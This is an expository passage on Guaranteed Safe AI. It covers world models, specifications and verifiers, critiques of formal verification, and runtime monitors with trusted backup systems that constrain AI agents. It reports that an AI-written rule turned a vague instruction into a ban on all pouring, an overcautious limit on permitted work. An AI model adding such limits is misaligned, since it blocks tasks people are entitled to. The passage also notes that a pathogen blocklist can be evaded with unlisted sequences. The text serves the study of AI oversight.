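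Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide. The scale for world models runs from having none, through a trained simulator that nobody can interpret, to models proved consistent with the laws of physics. Specifications range from the intuitions of human judges to a description of everything people might want. Verifiers range from improvised tests to proofs short enough for a person to read. The three database conditions belong in the middle of the specification scale, among hand-written rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise.

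In one of their examples, which is close to the work of software agents, a language model translates a program from one programming language into another. The verifier has to show that both versions behave alike and that the new one lacks certain kinds of security flaws. Here the world model needs to cover only the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. Other examples, including medical diagnosis and stabilising the climate, are far more ambitious.

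Dalrymple and colleagues also calculate how errors in the world model weaken the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this lower bound is 99% for ten steps and 37% for a thousand. This is one reason to verify short stretches of operation and require a new proof before the system may continue. They also want a monitor to look for signs that the world model is wrong, and a trusted backup system to take over if it finds any.

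### Whether anyone can write the model and the specification

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, which ruled out certain internal faults in the program but did not guarantee a successful landing. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave about four-fifths of that risk.

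Dickson considers modelling and specification much harder than proving. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest checking DNA sequences before a machine makes them, to keep the risk of harmful uses below a set bound. Dickson argues that to predict exactly what a new virus would do, one would have to simulate a human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one especially simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Misinformation is even harder, because a genuine photograph can mislead in the wrong context, and the developer cannot know where a chatbot's answer will end up. Dickson expects AI to help with proofs long before it helps with modelling and specification.

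In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) similarly argues from experience with software testing that, even with a world model and a specification, somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the effort on asking directly what could go wrong and why, though he supports verification as one method among several.

The main reply is that a model can be correct without being exact. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. That prediction may be true even if nobody can predict the exact temperature or has measured every initial condition. The same reasoning supports the disturbance bounds for the car's brakes, and it works when the bounds are true and narrow enough to be useful. Martinez Suñe, replying to Dickson, adds that a specification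 may allow a small probability of harm, so the approach does not require a failure rate of zero. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

These replies are convincing for only some of the proposed uses. A DNA machine can refuse any sequence on a list of known pathogens without simulating a body, and Dalrymple and colleagues mention this narrower goal. This check resembles a list of permitted network addresses, and an attacker can look for a dangerous sequence that is not on the list. Predicting whether an unlisted sequence is harmful is the problem Dickson describes, and it remains hard even with a cautious bound.

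Human behaviour is the hardest part of the world to bound. A commenter on the reply to the critics asks how anyone would construct a sound model of human psychology. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing a set of possible behaviours and checking the specification against each. But a set wide enough to be certain of covering how people really behave may also include someone who reacts disastrously to any message, and the verifier would then reject every message. A motorway monitor that assumes other drivers may do anything has the same problem.

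A proof that depends on a model gives engineers a reason to check the model during operation, as ModelPlex does for physical systems. Another comment on the same reply, which dismisses useful bounds of this kind as "risible", is therefore mistaken in claiming that run-time monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee.

The difficulty remains in more recent work. Zheng and colleagues propose a research agenda that adds explicit world models and formal specifications to the Simplex design. The open problems they list still include writing the specifications and making sure that simplified models are faithful to the real system. They would let language models draft both the specifications and the models, provided that something independent checks the drafts.

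In AgentSpec, Wang and colleagues ran a small test of that idea by having OpenAI's o1 model write the rules instead of writing them themselves. For the coding agent, the model's rules caught 87% of the risky code in new cases. Some rules covered only the sensitive files named in the examples and missed similar ones. For the household robot, the model turned a vague instruction about pouring liquids safely into a ban on all pouring, which would also have stopped the robot from watering a plant.
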